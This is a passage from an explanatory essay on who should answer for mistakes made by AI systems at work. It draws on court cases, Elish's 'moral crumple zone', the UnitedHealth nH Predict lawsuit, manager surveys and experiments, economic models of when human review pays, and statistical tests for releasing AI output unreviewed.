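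In *Johnson v. Dunn* (Manasco, 2025), an American judge had to decide who at a law firm was responsible for citations from ChatGPT. A lawyer at Butler Snow asked ChatGPT for the citations and added them to a colleague's drafts of two motions. The colleague signed and filed the motions without checking the citations. The head of their practice group, whose name was also on the motions, hadn't checked them either. Manasco publicly reprimanded all three, removed them from the case and referred them to the Alabama State Bar. She did not sanction the firm, because it had warned its lawyers about AI and had a policy on using it.

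In both cases, the duty stayed with the people who signed the work, regardless of who had used the chatbot. This seems fair for citations, because a lawyer can look up a case in a legal database in a few minutes, is trained to read it, and can refuse to sign until it is verified. The same rule would be harder to justify for an employee who cannot check what she is approving.

### The moral crumple zone

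In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the blame. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here the operator is harmed and the technological system is protected.

One of her examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but it only showed that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Another example is the crash of Air France flight 447 into the Atlantic in 2009, which killed 228 people. When ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots, who had little practice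 at flying by hand at high altitude, then stalled the plane.

The operators and pilots did make mistakes. Elish argues that engineers, managers and machines had come to share control of these systems, while people still saw the person at the controls as mainly responsible. Her cases illustrate how this happens, but she chose them for that purpose, so they don't show how often it happens in offices.

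A 2018 crash in Arizona is a harder case because the operator was clearly at fault. A self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian while the safety driver was looking at her phone. Federal investigators blamed her inattention, but they also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that comes from monitoring automation. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She deserved some of the blame, but she was the only party a criminal court punished.

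### Why firms still name a person

Firms have reasons to attach an employee's name to an AI's work, though one might conclude from Elish's argument that they shouldn't. A customer who gets a wrong reply needs someone who can explain it and put it right, which is difficult if the shop can only tell her that the software decided. An employee who knows that customers will come to her also has a reason to read the draft.

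Many managers agree. ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* quotes Daria Hvizdalova, head of AI adoption at the software company Make, on AI workflows: "If nobody's name is on it, it shouldn't be running." ITPro adds that the named owner must have the authority to change or suspend the workflow. Without that authority, naming an owner could create the problem Elish describes. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) warns that naming one owner may shift blame onto the nearest employee, who approved a system she didn't design, can't fully inspect and had little power to stop.

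The two positions are compatible if the firm separates answering a complaint from taking the punishment. The refund employee can phone the customer, explain the mistake and arrange the payment. Whether she should also receive a warning depends on why she missed the mistake. But if she can neither explain the reply nor change it, her name on it doesn't help the customer either.

### Case managers and the nH Predict algorithm

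A dispute over an American health insurer shows why it matters whether the named person can depart from the AI's output. UnitedHealth runs Medicare Advantage plans, private versions of the public insurance for older people. Its subsidiary naviHealth used an algorithm, nH Predict, to estimate how long a patient would need nursing home care by comparing them with past patients. Case managers at naviHealth followed the patient's progress and dealt with the nursing home and the family.

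Ross and Herman (2023) reported on these employees for the health news outlet STAT in *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care*. According to former staff and internal documents, managers set a target of keeping patients' stays within 3% of the algorithm's estimate, and later tightened it to 1%.

Suppose a case manager has 20 patients, each with an estimated stay of 20 days, and the target applies to all of them together. The estimates add up to 400 days, so a 3% margin allows 12 extra days and a 1% margin allows 4. With the 3% margin, she could support an extra week for one patient who was recovering slowly, but with the 1% margin that week would put her over the target unless other patients left early. If the target applied to each patient separately, a 1% margin on a 20-day estimate would allow less than five extra hours.

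Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. They allege that the company used the nH Predict algorithm in place of doctors' judgement, and that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the algorithm's estimates. UnitedHealth says the lawsuit has no merit and denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It describes the tool as a guide that helps staff tell families and care providers what help a patient may need. According to the company, physicians make any decision to refuse coverage, following Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

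In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* (2025), Judge Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let two contract claims continue. According to the insurance documents, clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so the court can examine whether UnitedHealth kept that promise. The judge did not decide whether the allegations are true.

The families also claim that more than 90% of the refusals that patients appealed were overturned, and they call this the algorithm's error rate. But they say only about 0.2% of patients appeal, and people with strong cases are more likely to do so. The overturn rate is therefore weak evidence of how often the refusals that weren't appealed were wrong.

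If the reported targets are accurate, the case managers were in a moral crumple zone. A family could speak to a named case manager, but she risked her job by arguing for a longer stay. If UnitedHealth's account is accurate, the physicians who refused cover had the authority to disagree with the estimate, and it is fair to ask them to explain their decisions. Both accounts could be partly right, since a physician who is free to decide may still rely on a recommendation from a case manager under pressure.

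Records of individual cases could help settle this by showing how often case managers and physicians departed from the estimate, and what happened to those who did so most. If stays moved closer to the estimates when the target margin fell from 3% to 1%, although the patients and the algorithm were the same, the target was probably influencing decisions about care.

### Who business leaders think should answer

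Most firms haven't set such a target, and many haven't even agreed on who is responsible. For Knowledge at Wharton's *2026 AI Adoption Report* (2026), researchers at the Wharton business school and the research firm GBK Collective asked more than 1,000 business leaders at American companies who is responsible when an AI agent makes a consequential mistake. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* gives the results.

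| Who is responsible | Share of leaders |
| --- | --- |
| The employee using the AI | About a quarter |
| That employee's manager | About a quarter |
| The company's risk team | About a quarter |
| The AI vendor | About 10% |
| Unsure | About 10% |

On these figures, two leaders picked at random would name the same party only about one time in five. But they work at different companies, and one firm may have good reasons to give the job to its risk team while another gives it to managers, so the survey doesn't show that colleagues at the same firm disagree. Respondents apparently had to pick one answer, since the shares add up to about 95%, but several people can be answerable for different parts of the same mistake.

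Jeremy Korst, who co-led the study, told Bloomberg that when he asks senior leaders who is responsible for AI errors, they most often reply that they had never thought about it, according to *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?* in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh.

Surveys of other groups also found confusion. *Companies are spending trillions on AI* (Gerut, 2026) reports that only 34% of top executives said it was consistently clear which executive or team makes decisions about AI, compared with 53% of board members. Workers may be even less certain. In a survey by the software company Asana, described in Startups Magazine, 39% said that nobody is responsible when an AI agent fails or that they didn't know who is. Another 20% blamed the user, 18% the IT team and 9% whoever created the agent.

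The Wharton survey also asked how much autonomy firms allow AI. Báo Hà Tĩnh reports that 48% of the managers let AI carry out work once a person has approved it. Another 35% use it for suggestions or drafts and leave the final decision to a person. The other 17% let it act autonomously, with monitoring or spot checks. Wharton and GBK Collective's *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (2026) gives the same 17% and reports that 67% use agents to complete tasks or run workflows. So at more than four in five firms, a person approves the AI's work or makes the final decision, and could take the blame for a mistake.

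### Calling the AI an employee

Some firms give their AI agents names and job titles, and list them on the organisation chart. A manager who thinks of an agent as a colleague may feel less responsible for its mistakes and check its work less carefully. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested this with managers in finance and human resources. They first surveyed 1,261 managers, and 23% said their firm lists AI agents on an organisation or workflow chart.

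About a week later, the managers had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing planted errors. Finance managers received budgets, and human resources managers received job descriptions. Managers in the same field saw the same documents, but the researchers randomly varied what they told them about the author. Some managers read that they themselves had used an AI tool to write the drafts. Others read that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee who had reported to them for six months and appeared on the organisation chart. A third group read the same about Alex, a human employee.

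Across the 813 managers in the analysis, the label had no statistically significant effect on any of the main outcomes, but the "AI employee" label did make a difference at firms that already list AI agents. The right-hand column of the following table adds the estimated effect of that label to the average for the "AI tool" label.

| Managers at firms that list AI agents | "AI tool" | "AI employee" |
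| --- | --- | --- |
| Planted errors caught | 37% | 30% |
| Asked for another reviewer | 50% | 72% |
| Responsibility given to themselves | 51% | 42% |
| Responsibility given to the AI | 19% | 27% |

Performance didn't fall similarly among managers who were told that a human employee had written the drafts, so the problem wasn't simply that managers trusted a subordinate. Wiles and colleagues suggest that managers shift responsibility to an AI employee even though a firm can't discipline it and a court can't hold it liable.

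BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports 18% fewer errors found in a study of more than 1,200 managers, without mentioning that the paper found the effect only in one group. The paper's own headline figure is a fall of 16% in a score that combines the share of errors caught with the share of flagged passages that really were errors. The share caught fell by 19%, from 37% to 30%. (Some of the differences may come from a later version of the paper.)

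The result needs another test before a firm relies on it. If 23% of the 813 managers worked at firms that list AI agents, only about 60 of them were in each label group. The label's effect on errors caught was 8.6 percentage points worse at these firms than at others, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 16 points. The researchers also couldn't randomly assign managers to firms. They found that company size, industry and managers' own use of AI didn't explain the pattern, but another difference between the firms might.

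The extra requests for a second reviewer may have been sensible. Managers who asked for one earned money if they had caught less than half of the errors and lost money if they had caught most of them. They caught 30% on average, so asking was usually the right decision. At firms that list AI agents, managers with the "AI employee" label made the right decision about 17 percentage points more often than those with the "AI tool" label. They seem to have been partly aware that they had checked less well.

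Managers in every group missed more than half of the errors on average, even when they thought of the AI as a tool. Most were experienced and regularly reviewed documents. An employer that treats every missed error as misconduct would have to discipline nearly all of these managers.

### When it is fair to blame a reviewer

Blaming a reviewer for a bad output makes sense only if she had a real chance to stop it. She needed the time, information and competence to notice the mistake, the authority to refuse the output, and the ability to use that authority without harming herself. If any of these five conditions is missing, the others may not help.

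- **Time.** If a proper check takes four minutes, an employee can review 15 drafts an hour. If her manager expects 30, she can't have checked them all. With agents that carry out whole tasks, the safe number is less obvious. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) considers it crucial to find out how many agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate.
- **Information.** She can't correct "three working days" if neither the order record nor the refund policy gives the bank's real payment time.
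- **Competence.** She needs to know enough to recognise a mistake. The English judges took the barrister's inexperience into account, although she was still responsible for what she had filed.
- **Authority to refuse.** If the software sends the reply after ten minutes whatever she does, she is only watching it.
- **No penalty for refusing.** A reviewer who loses her bonus for rejecting too many drafts has authority that she can't afford to use. The reported nH Predict targets would fail this condition even if every case manager had plenty of time and expertise.

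Even when all five conditions are met, she will miss some errors. If she catches 80% of bad drafts, for example, she will miss one in five while doing her job well. The shop should therefore judge her by how she checks and by her catch rate over many drafts, measured, for instance, with planted errors. A single missed error is weak evidence of carelessness, unless the records show that she approved the draft without opening the order.

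Almost anyone can claim to have had too little time. The shop can guard against this by writing down in advance how many minutes a draft should take, which records the reviewer must open and what she should do when she falls behind. If she then approves drafts unread and tells nobody, she has less of an excuse, though she still has one if her manager punished the last person who complained.

### The employee, the manager, the process owner and the executive

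If a condition is missing, the next question is who could have supplied it. At the homeware shop, the process owner is the person in charge of the drafting software and the help articles it uses. Responsibility for the lamp reply might be divided as follows.

| Person | What they control | What they could fairly answer for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employee | Her own checking | Approving "three working days" when the correct time was on her screen and she had time to read it |
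| Manager | Workload, training and targets | Expecting 30 drafts an hour, or penalising staff for rejecting drafts |
| Process owner | Help articles, rules and what the software may send | Leaving the old payment time online after staff had reported it |
| Executive | Budget, staffing and whether to use the AI | Ignoring warnings that there were too few reviewers |

More than one row can apply to the same reply. The employee may have skipped a check she had time for, and the process owner may have ignored the faulty article for months. Her carelessness doesn't excuse his failure to fix the article, and he can prevent far more errors by correcting it than she can by reading each draft.

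Donna Wilczek of the software company Basware says in ITPro that "accountability follows ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake." The lawyers' cases show that this is too simple, since the person closest to a mistake may also have been able to stop it. The principle works better for mistakes that no reviewer could have caught. Leeron Walter, an executive at a company that sells employee-monitoring software, described one to Bloomberg, in an account retold by Entrepreneur. An employee at a large American retailer used AI to automate customer emails, and a mistake in the instructions sent false refund and cancellation notices to more than 18,000 customers in under six hours. Checking those emails at four minutes each would have taken 1,200 hours. The employee wrote the faulty instructions, but whoever allowed them to be used on live customers without a trial run or a limit on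 the number of emails is more accountable.

The same five conditions apply to managers as to their staff. If an executive halves a manager's team and the manager sets a quota of 30 drafts an hour as a result, she can't easily give reviewers more time. Much of the responsibility moves to the executive if the manager has reported the problem and asked for a lower quota, but it stays with the manager if she has said that everything is fine.

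Executives can also end up answering for systems they didn't control. Estado de Minas' *Executivos de TI esperam responder por falhas de agentes de IA* (2026) describes a survey of 1,001 senior IT decision-makers at large American companies. Three in four expected IT leaders to be held responsible if an AI agent broke company policy, exposed data or harmed a customer. Nearly a quarter thought they would lose their own jobs over a serious public incident. Yet respondents said business units and employees had deployed a third of the agents without IT's oversight. Workato, which sells software for controlling AI agents, paid for the survey, so it had an interest in showing that IT leaders were worried.

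If a sales team secretly connects an agent to the customer database and the head of IT has no power to stop it, she can reasonably object to being held answerable. Her chief executive has a weaker objection, because he can order a list of every agent in use, require approval for new ones and give her the power to switch them off. If he doesn't know what the company's agents are doing, he can fairly be held answerable for not having found out.

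## When is a human reviewer worth the cost, and to whom?

An executive who decides how many reviewers to employ has to compare what they cost with what they save. Review saves the losses from the errors that reviewers catch. It costs their time, plus the cost of the good outputs they wrongly reject. Let e be the share of outputs that are bad, c the catch rate and f the false rejection rate, as in the formula for the released error rate. If each review costs k, each released error costs L and each wrong rejection costs w, review pays when

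e·c·L > k + (1−e)·f·w

### 1,000 letters to customers

Suppose an AI drafts 1,000 letters for an insurance company. A reviewer catches 70% of the bad ones and wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones. Each review costs $5, each bad letter sent costs $500, and each wrong rejection costs $20 in delay and repeated work. The example leaves out the cost of redoing bad letters.

| | AI right 70% of the time | AI right 98% of the time |
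| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad letters caught | 210 | 14 |
| Losses avoided | $105,000 | $7,000 |
| Cost of reviewing | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Cost of wrong rejections | $1,400 | $1,960 |
| Net gain from review | $98,600 | $40 |

The better AI makes far fewer errors, but reading a letter still costs $5. Review breaks even when the error rate is (k + f·w)/(c·L + f·w), which is 7/352, or just under 2%.

The company is so close to the break-even point that it can't be sure whether review saves money. Even after a test with 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 81%, so reviewing the better AI's letters could bring anything from a $1,360 loss to a $1,140 gain.

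The cost of an error matters as much as how often errors occur. If a released error cost only $20, reviewing the weaker AI's letters would lose $2,200, even though 30% of them are bad. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a theoretical paper about software that reads financial documents, derives a similar rule. Review is worthwhile if the AI's chance of being right is below 1 − r − k/L, where r is the chance that an output is still wrong after review, k is the cost of the review, and L is the loss from an error. If r is 1%, the threshold for a $5 review is 98% when an error would lose $500 and 89% when it would lose $50, so a company shouldn't apply the same threshold to every kind of output.

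### A rare error that costs $1 million

Now suppose one of the better AI's 20 bad letters would cost $1 million instead of $500, perhaps because it confirms that a policy covers a factory fire when it doesn't. The expected gain from review rises from $40 to about $700,000. Even if such a mistake occurs only once in 100,000 letters, the expected gain is still about $7,000 per 1,000 letters.

The company may not know it faces this risk. If it has sent 10,000 letters, there is a 90% chance that none contained such an error. In that case, its records would show an average loss of $500 per error, and review would seem barely worth the cost.

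The calculation also assumes that the reviewer catches 70% of the million-dollar errors. If she catches only 5% of them, catching them adds about $500, not $7,000, to the value of reviewing 1,000 letters. The company might do better to have software hold back every letter that confirms a claim above $50,000, and give a specialist an hour to check each one.

### When someone else bears part of the loss

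So far, L has been the whole loss, whoever bears it. But a company may bear only part of it, for example because the vendor has agreed to cover some losses or because many customers never complain. If the insurer bears half, reviewing the better AI's letters saves it $3,500 but costs it $6,960, leaving it $3,460 worse off. When everyone's losses are counted, review saves only $40 more than it costs.

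Suppose the company bears half the loss from AI errors. At 98% accuracy, society loses almost nothing if the company stops reviewing. At 97%, review would gain $3,560 overall but leave the company $1,690 worse off. The company has a reason to drop worthwhile review when accuracy is between about 96% and 98%. At 70% accuracy, even a company that bore only a tenth of the loss would gain $4,100 from review. Shifting the loss to others therefore matters most when the AI is accurate enough to make the decision about review close.

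*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Steven Shavell's economic analysis of accident law to this problem. Under this analysis, liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost. If several parties can reduce it, any party that faces no liability will do too little to prevent it. The vendor can improve the model and the insurer can check the letters, so both should face some liability.

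Making the operator, the company that uses the AI, pay for the AI's errors doesn't always lead to more checking. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) finds, in a theoretical model, that holding operators liable can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor the system. If checking is too expensive or catches too few errors, the operator will pay for the errors and let them continue.

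Whether review saves the insurer money also depends on how a court divides the loss. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes a 2026 Colorado law that covers discrimination claims over important decisions influenced by automated systems. The law divides fault between developers and deployers according to how much each was to blame. As a simplified example, suppose a court would make the insurer pay half the loss if it reviewed its letters and all of it if it didn't. With the better AI, skipping review would cost the insurer $10,000. Reviewing would cost $6,960, plus $1,500 for its share of the six missed errors, so the insurer would save $1,540 by reviewing. If it had to pay half the loss either way, reviewing would cost it $3,460 more than skipping review.

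American states are about to face a similar change in who pays for errors, though the errors mostly don't come from AI. States decide which households receive food assistance under a programme called SNAP, but the federal government has historically paid for all the benefits. According to *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026), from October 2027 a state with a payment error rate of 6% or higher must pay a share of the cost, starting at 5% of its benefit spending. This gives states a strong reason to have experienced staff check cases before paying. In one state, checking a case for income errors took less than five minutes, and the state projected that checking selected cases would cut its error rate by about a quarter.

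The 6% threshold gives states uneven incentives. A state that pays out $1 billion in benefits would save $50 million in charges by reducing its error rate from 6.1% to 5.9%, but no more by reducing it to 3%. Some states have considered restricting eligibility or leaving the programme. A company that becomes liable for its AI's errors might likewise stop offering a service instead of checking the output.

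Liability can also affect how carefully people check. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who searches a draft for one possible error. In its example, the error takes five minutes to find on average and ten to repair, but creates 600 minutes of work if the worker releases it. Finding it saves 590 minutes, so the worker should keep checking until the chance of releasing an error falls to 5/590, or 0.85%.

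If 2% of drafts contain an error, the best checking time is 4.3 minutes. If the worker or their employer bears only 300 of the 600 minutes lost to each released error, the best checking time for them falls to about 45 seconds, and the share of drafts released with an error doubles to 1.7%. A manager who only counted completed reviews would notice no change. In this model, a better AI makes work faster but not more accurate, because the worker checks less. Accuracy improves only once the AI's error rate is too low for checking to be worthwhile.

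### What the worker chooses

A company can require its staff to review every output, but the staff decide how much effort to put in. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that shallow review becomes rational when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, even for someone who intends to be careful.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, turn this into a mathematical model. A worker chooses d, the probability of giving a task to the AI, and s, the effort they put into checking its output. Both range from 0 to 1. The worker succeeds with probability h when doing the task by hand, and the AI succeeds with probability a. If the AI is wrong, the worker notices with probability D(s) and redoes the task. The overall chance of success is

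p = (1−d)·h + d·a + d·(1−a)·D(s)·h

The three terms are the worker succeeding by hand, the AI succeeding, and the worker successfully redoing a task after catching the AI's error. The expected cost of the work is

cost = (1−d)·H + d·[A + V(s) + (1−a)·D(s)·H]

Here H is the cost of doing the task by hand, A is the cost of running the AI and V(s) is the cost of checking. If success is worth B to the worker and failure costs them F, they choose d and s to maximise

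B·p − F·(1−p) − cost

The institution has its own benefit B′ and loss F′, and feels only a fraction ξ of the worker's cost. It wants to maximise

B′·p − F′·(1−p) − ξ·cost

The institution typically has more to lose from a failure than the worker does, but the worker bears the full effort of checking. The institution therefore wants more checking than the worker chooses to do.

Huang and colleagues show that the worker will do one of three things: work by hand, use the AI and check its output, or use the AI without checking. The worker's payoff is linear in d, the share of work given to the AI, so the best choice is to give the AI either all of the work or none of it. A small change in the AI or in the worker's skill can therefore cause a sudden change in what the worker does.

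The results below come from putting Huang and colleagues' illustrative numbers into these equations. Both workers are right 75% of the time when they do the task by hand, but at full effort the weak checker would catch 17% of the AI's errors and the strong checker 67%.

| | AI right 65% of the time | AI right 70% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak checker's choice | Works by hand | Uses the AI without checking |
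| Weak checker's success rate | 75% | 70% |
| Strong checker's choice | Uses the AI and checks | Uses the AI and checks |
| Strong checker's success rate | 81% | 83% |

The weak checker does worse work when the AI improves, because the AI has become just good enough that relying on it is worth the saved effort. The checker's payoff rises from 3.5 to 3.8, while the institution's falls from 7.2 to 6.2. The checker is acting rationally and knows exactly how accurate the AI is, so automation bias isn't needed to explain the institution's loss.

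This loss doesn't last if the AI keeps improving. With these numbers, once the AI is right about 74% of the time, the institution is better off with the AI's unchecked output than with the weak checker's manual work. The disagreement about checking lasts longer. The strong checker stops checking when the AI is right about 95% of the time, but the institution would want some checking until that figure reaches about 99%.

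The model covers one worker doing one task and leaves out learning. It assumes that more effort catches more errors, with diminishing returns, and that each additional unit of effort is at least as burdensome as the last. It also assumes that the institution has more at stake than the worker, after weighting the worker's stake by ξ. Huang and colleagues relax several assumptions and still find that workers rationally check too little. The problem is worse when workers overestimate the AI. The model still assumes that the worker never mistakes a good output for a bad one, which favours checking.

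The evidence for the model is thin. Huang and colleagues fitted it to one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician matched the experts on 17 cases without AI and on 15 with it, while taking about a third less time with AI. AI alone matched them on 14. You would expect this pattern from someone who checks too little, but the clinician's two scores differ by only two cases, and the researchers present the exercise as an illustration.

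Lijo provides some evidence of sudden switching, although the experiment used an AI reviewer instead of people. The reviewer knew the costs and could check nine figures in each brief. When told the drafter's true error rate, it tended to check everything or nothing, switching near the break-even point for checking. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they really were, it checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate.

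### Paying people to produce or to check

Pay can widen the gap between what workers and their employers want. Fahn and Li, economists at the University of Hong Kong, argue that firms tend to reward work they can see, such as finished reports and slides. AI makes it easy to produce a plausible report, but checking whether the report is right is still slow and mostly invisible. If workers are paid for what they produce, they will put too little effort into checking.

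*Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) shows why a simple bonus might not solve this. Suppose careful work always produces a good report, while careless work does so 90% of the time. The firm can't see how careful a worker is and can't fine them, so it pays a bonus for a good report. Being careful raises the chance of the bonus by only 10 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least ten times the extra effort that careful work takes.

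Fahn and colleagues assume that AI saves more effort on passable work than on careful work. In this invented example, a good report is worth $200 to the firm and the worker has no better job to go to.

| | Before AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of effort, careless work | $8 | $3 |
| Cost of effort, careful work | $10 | $7 |
| Bonus needed for careful work | $20 | $40 |
| Firm's profit from careful work | $180 | $160 |
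| Firm's profit from careless work | $172 | $177 |

Before AI, the firm pays for careful work and makes $180, and the worker is $10 better off after allowing for effort. With AI, the firm settles for careless work and makes $177, and the worker's pay only compensates for their effort. The firm and the worker are both worse off, even though AI has made careful and careless work easier. The firm might prefer to do without AI, but workers may start using it on their own.

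The result depends on the assumption about effort, which researchers can test. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025) video-recorded people working with and without generative AI and measured how the quality of their work rose with the time they spent on it. According to Fahn and colleagues, that study found that AI can reduce how much extra effort improves quality.

Fahn and Li propose two remedies. A firm can define in advance what counts as correct, as the refund desk did when it wrote a rule about payment times. For work that depends on judgement, it can change the incentives so that catching a subtle error or challenging a plausible but wrong conclusion helps someone get promoted. Firms that do neither may break jobs into standard pieces that are easy to check, leaving workers less room for judgement.

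Rewarding reviewers for catching errors can lead them to reject good work. If the insurer paid its reviewer for every letter she rejected, she could earn the most by rejecting all of them. It could instead base part of her pay on how many planted errors she catches and deduct something for each good letter she rejects. Huang and colleagues suggest rewarding checking itself if the employer can observe it, which in their model makes more workers check. But checking can be hard to observe, because software can record that a reviewer opened the policy document but not whether she read it.

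A firm may also hesitate to pay for checking when its competitors don't. Catalini and co-authors argue, according to MIT Sloan, that competitive pressure leads some companies to deploy AI before people have fully checked it.

### What the cost rule leaves out

Some checks are compulsory even if they cost more than they save. A lawyer must still check citations even when errors have become rare. The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems, and *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points out that merely having a person present won't satisfy that requirement.

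A company can also set limits of its own that cost savings can't override. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* proposes a maximum error rate for each critical item, such as an amount, a currency or whether a payment is incoming or outgoing. The company may skip human review of the AI's output only if it has enough statistical evidence that every rate is within its limit. It then chooses by expected cost, but only among the arrangements that meet all the limits.

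The rule also gives no value to an explanation or an appeal. Someone whose insurance claim is refused may want to know why and to speak to a person who can change the decision, even if the refusal was correct. Appeals are also a poor measure of losses. If as few people appeal as the families in the UnitedHealth lawsuit say, a company that counted only successful appeals could miss nearly all of its wrong refusals. Still, this is mainly a reason to have capable people handle appeals, and they needn't be the people who read every letter before it goes out.

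Review can prevent future errors as well as catch present ones. Suppose one outdated help article causes 5 of the 20 errors in every 1,000 letters. Once a reviewer notices the problem and someone corrects the article, the insurer saves $2,500 on every 1,000 letters it later sends unreviewed. A reviewer who reads every letter and catches 70% of these errors will find the first one after about 290 letters on average. If she reads one letter in ten, she will find it after about 2,900 letters sent, at a tenth of the cost per letter. Because correcting the article prevents later errors, reading a sample may be worthwhile even when full review costs more than it saves.

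Finally, a company that dismisses its reviewers may be unable to replace them quickly. If an update reduced the AI's accuracy from 98% to 90%, review would again be worth $28,200 per 1,000 letters, and the insurer would lose that amount until it had trained new staff. Training them could be harder if AI has also taken over the junior work. Fahn and colleagues cite theoretical work by Ide (2025) on how automating early-career tasks can weaken the transfer of tacit knowledge, which people learn by working alongside others. A single company has limited reason to preserve this expertise, because the reviewers it trains can leave for a competitor.

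## How can an organisation test which outputs may go out unreviewed?

Whether the insurer should keep reviewing its letters depended on whether the AI was right 98% of the time or slightly less. Before it stops reviewing, the insurer can measure the AI's accuracy by having experts check a random sample of the letters it would send unreviewed.

Suppose the insurer will accept errors in fewer than 5% of unreviewed letters, a tolerance based on the costs of review and of errors. Experts check 59 letters and find no errors. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of finding no errors in 59 letters would be 0.95^59, or about 4.8%, and it would be lower if the error rate were higher. The insurer can therefore reject an error rate of 5% or more at the 5% significance level. For a tolerance of 1%, it needs 299 letters without an error.

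A good AI can easily fail this test through bad luck. If the insurer checks more letters, it can allow a few errors, which makes a good AI more likely to pass.

| Letters checked | Errors allowed | Chance of passing if 1% are bad | Chance of passing if 2% are bad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 59 | 0 | 55% | 30% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% | 44% |
| 181 | 4 | 96% | 70% |

The insurer has to choose a row before it sees any results. If it repeats a failed test every month until the AI passes, an AI that is too inaccurate could eventually pass by luck.

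Trying many release rules at once causes the same problem. The insurer might consider 20 rules, such as releasing letters about claims under $500 or under $1,000. If all 20 were unsafe and their results were independent, at least one would pass the 59-letter test up to about 64% of the time. The simplest correction divides the 5% risk equally among the rules, leaving 0.25% for each. Each rule then needs 117 letters without an error instead of 59.

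### Testing a workflow that checks itself

*Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) extends this test to systems in which one AI checks another. A generator drafts an answer, and a verifier gives it feedback and a score from 0 to 1. If the score reaches a set threshold, the software releases the answer. If not, the generator revises it and tries again. After a set number of failed attempts, the task goes to a human expert.

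A release rule in this system consists of a threshold and a limit on attempts. The firm chooses a rule as follows.

1. It lists the rules it would consider. Three thresholds and limits of one to ten attempts make 30 rules.
2. It runs the system on pilot tasks and assigns each task to one of the thresholds at random. When an answer passes, an expert judges whether it meets the firm's standard. If an answer passes on the third attempt, the expert's judgement counts for every rule with that threshold and a limit of three or more.
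3. For each rule, it counts the answers the rule would have released (R) and the errors among them (B). It then calculates the probability of finding B errors or fewer if the error rate were exactly the tolerance α.
4. It approves the rules whose probabilities are low enough, after correcting for the number of rules.
5. It uses the approved rule that releases the largest share of the pilot tasks. If it can't approve any rule, experts keep all the work.

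The probability in the third step is an exact binomial p-value:

p = P(Binomial(R, α) ≤ B)

With no errors, this is (1−α)^R, the same calculation as in the 59-letter test.

For the correction, Cho and Sun use a weighted version of Holm's method. Before the pilot, the firm divides δ, the total risk it will accept of approving an unsafe rule, among the rules. It then ranks the rules by their p-values divided by their shares, starting with the lowest. The first rule passes if its p-value is no more than its share of δ. The firm then divides that share among the remaining rules, which makes the next test slightly easier. It stops at the first failure. The method works even though several rules use the same expert judgements.

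If δ is 10%, the chance that the firm chooses a rule with a released error rate above its tolerance is at most 10%. The calculation doesn't require the verifier's scores to be accurate, because the evidence comes from the experts.

### Why a stricter verifier can release worse answers

A firm might hope to avoid the expert work by demanding a very high score from the verifier. Cho and Sun construct an example that shows why this can fail. An AI makes up to three attempts at each of three tasks. Its first and third attempts are always right and its second is always wrong, but the verifier gives these scores:

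| Task | First attempt (right) | Second attempt (wrong) | Third attempt (right) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| B | 0 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

With a threshold of 0.25, the software releases the first answer to A, the second to B and the third to C, and one of the three is wrong. Raising the threshold to 0.5 sends A back for revision, and its second answer, which is wrong, passes. That makes two wrong answers out of three. With a threshold of 0.75, all three released answers are right.

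Allowing more attempts can also raise or lower the error rate. At the 0.25 threshold, a limit of one attempt releases only the right answer to A, so the error rate is zero. A second attempt adds the wrong answer to B, which raises the rate to one half, and a third attempt adds the right answer to C, which lowers it to one third.

Something similar happened when Cho and Sun ran a test on 1,476 difficult questions about company finances. At a threshold of 0.90, allowing a second attempt doubled the share of questions the AI answered but raised the error rate among released answers from 13.5% to 14.4%. But at a threshold of 1.00, allowing ten attempts instead of one cut that error rate from 6.3% to 1.5%, though the 6.3% comes from only 32 answers. Tasks that need several attempts tend to be harder, so a later answer that the verifier accepts may be worse than an early one.

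### What 5,000 expert evaluations achieved

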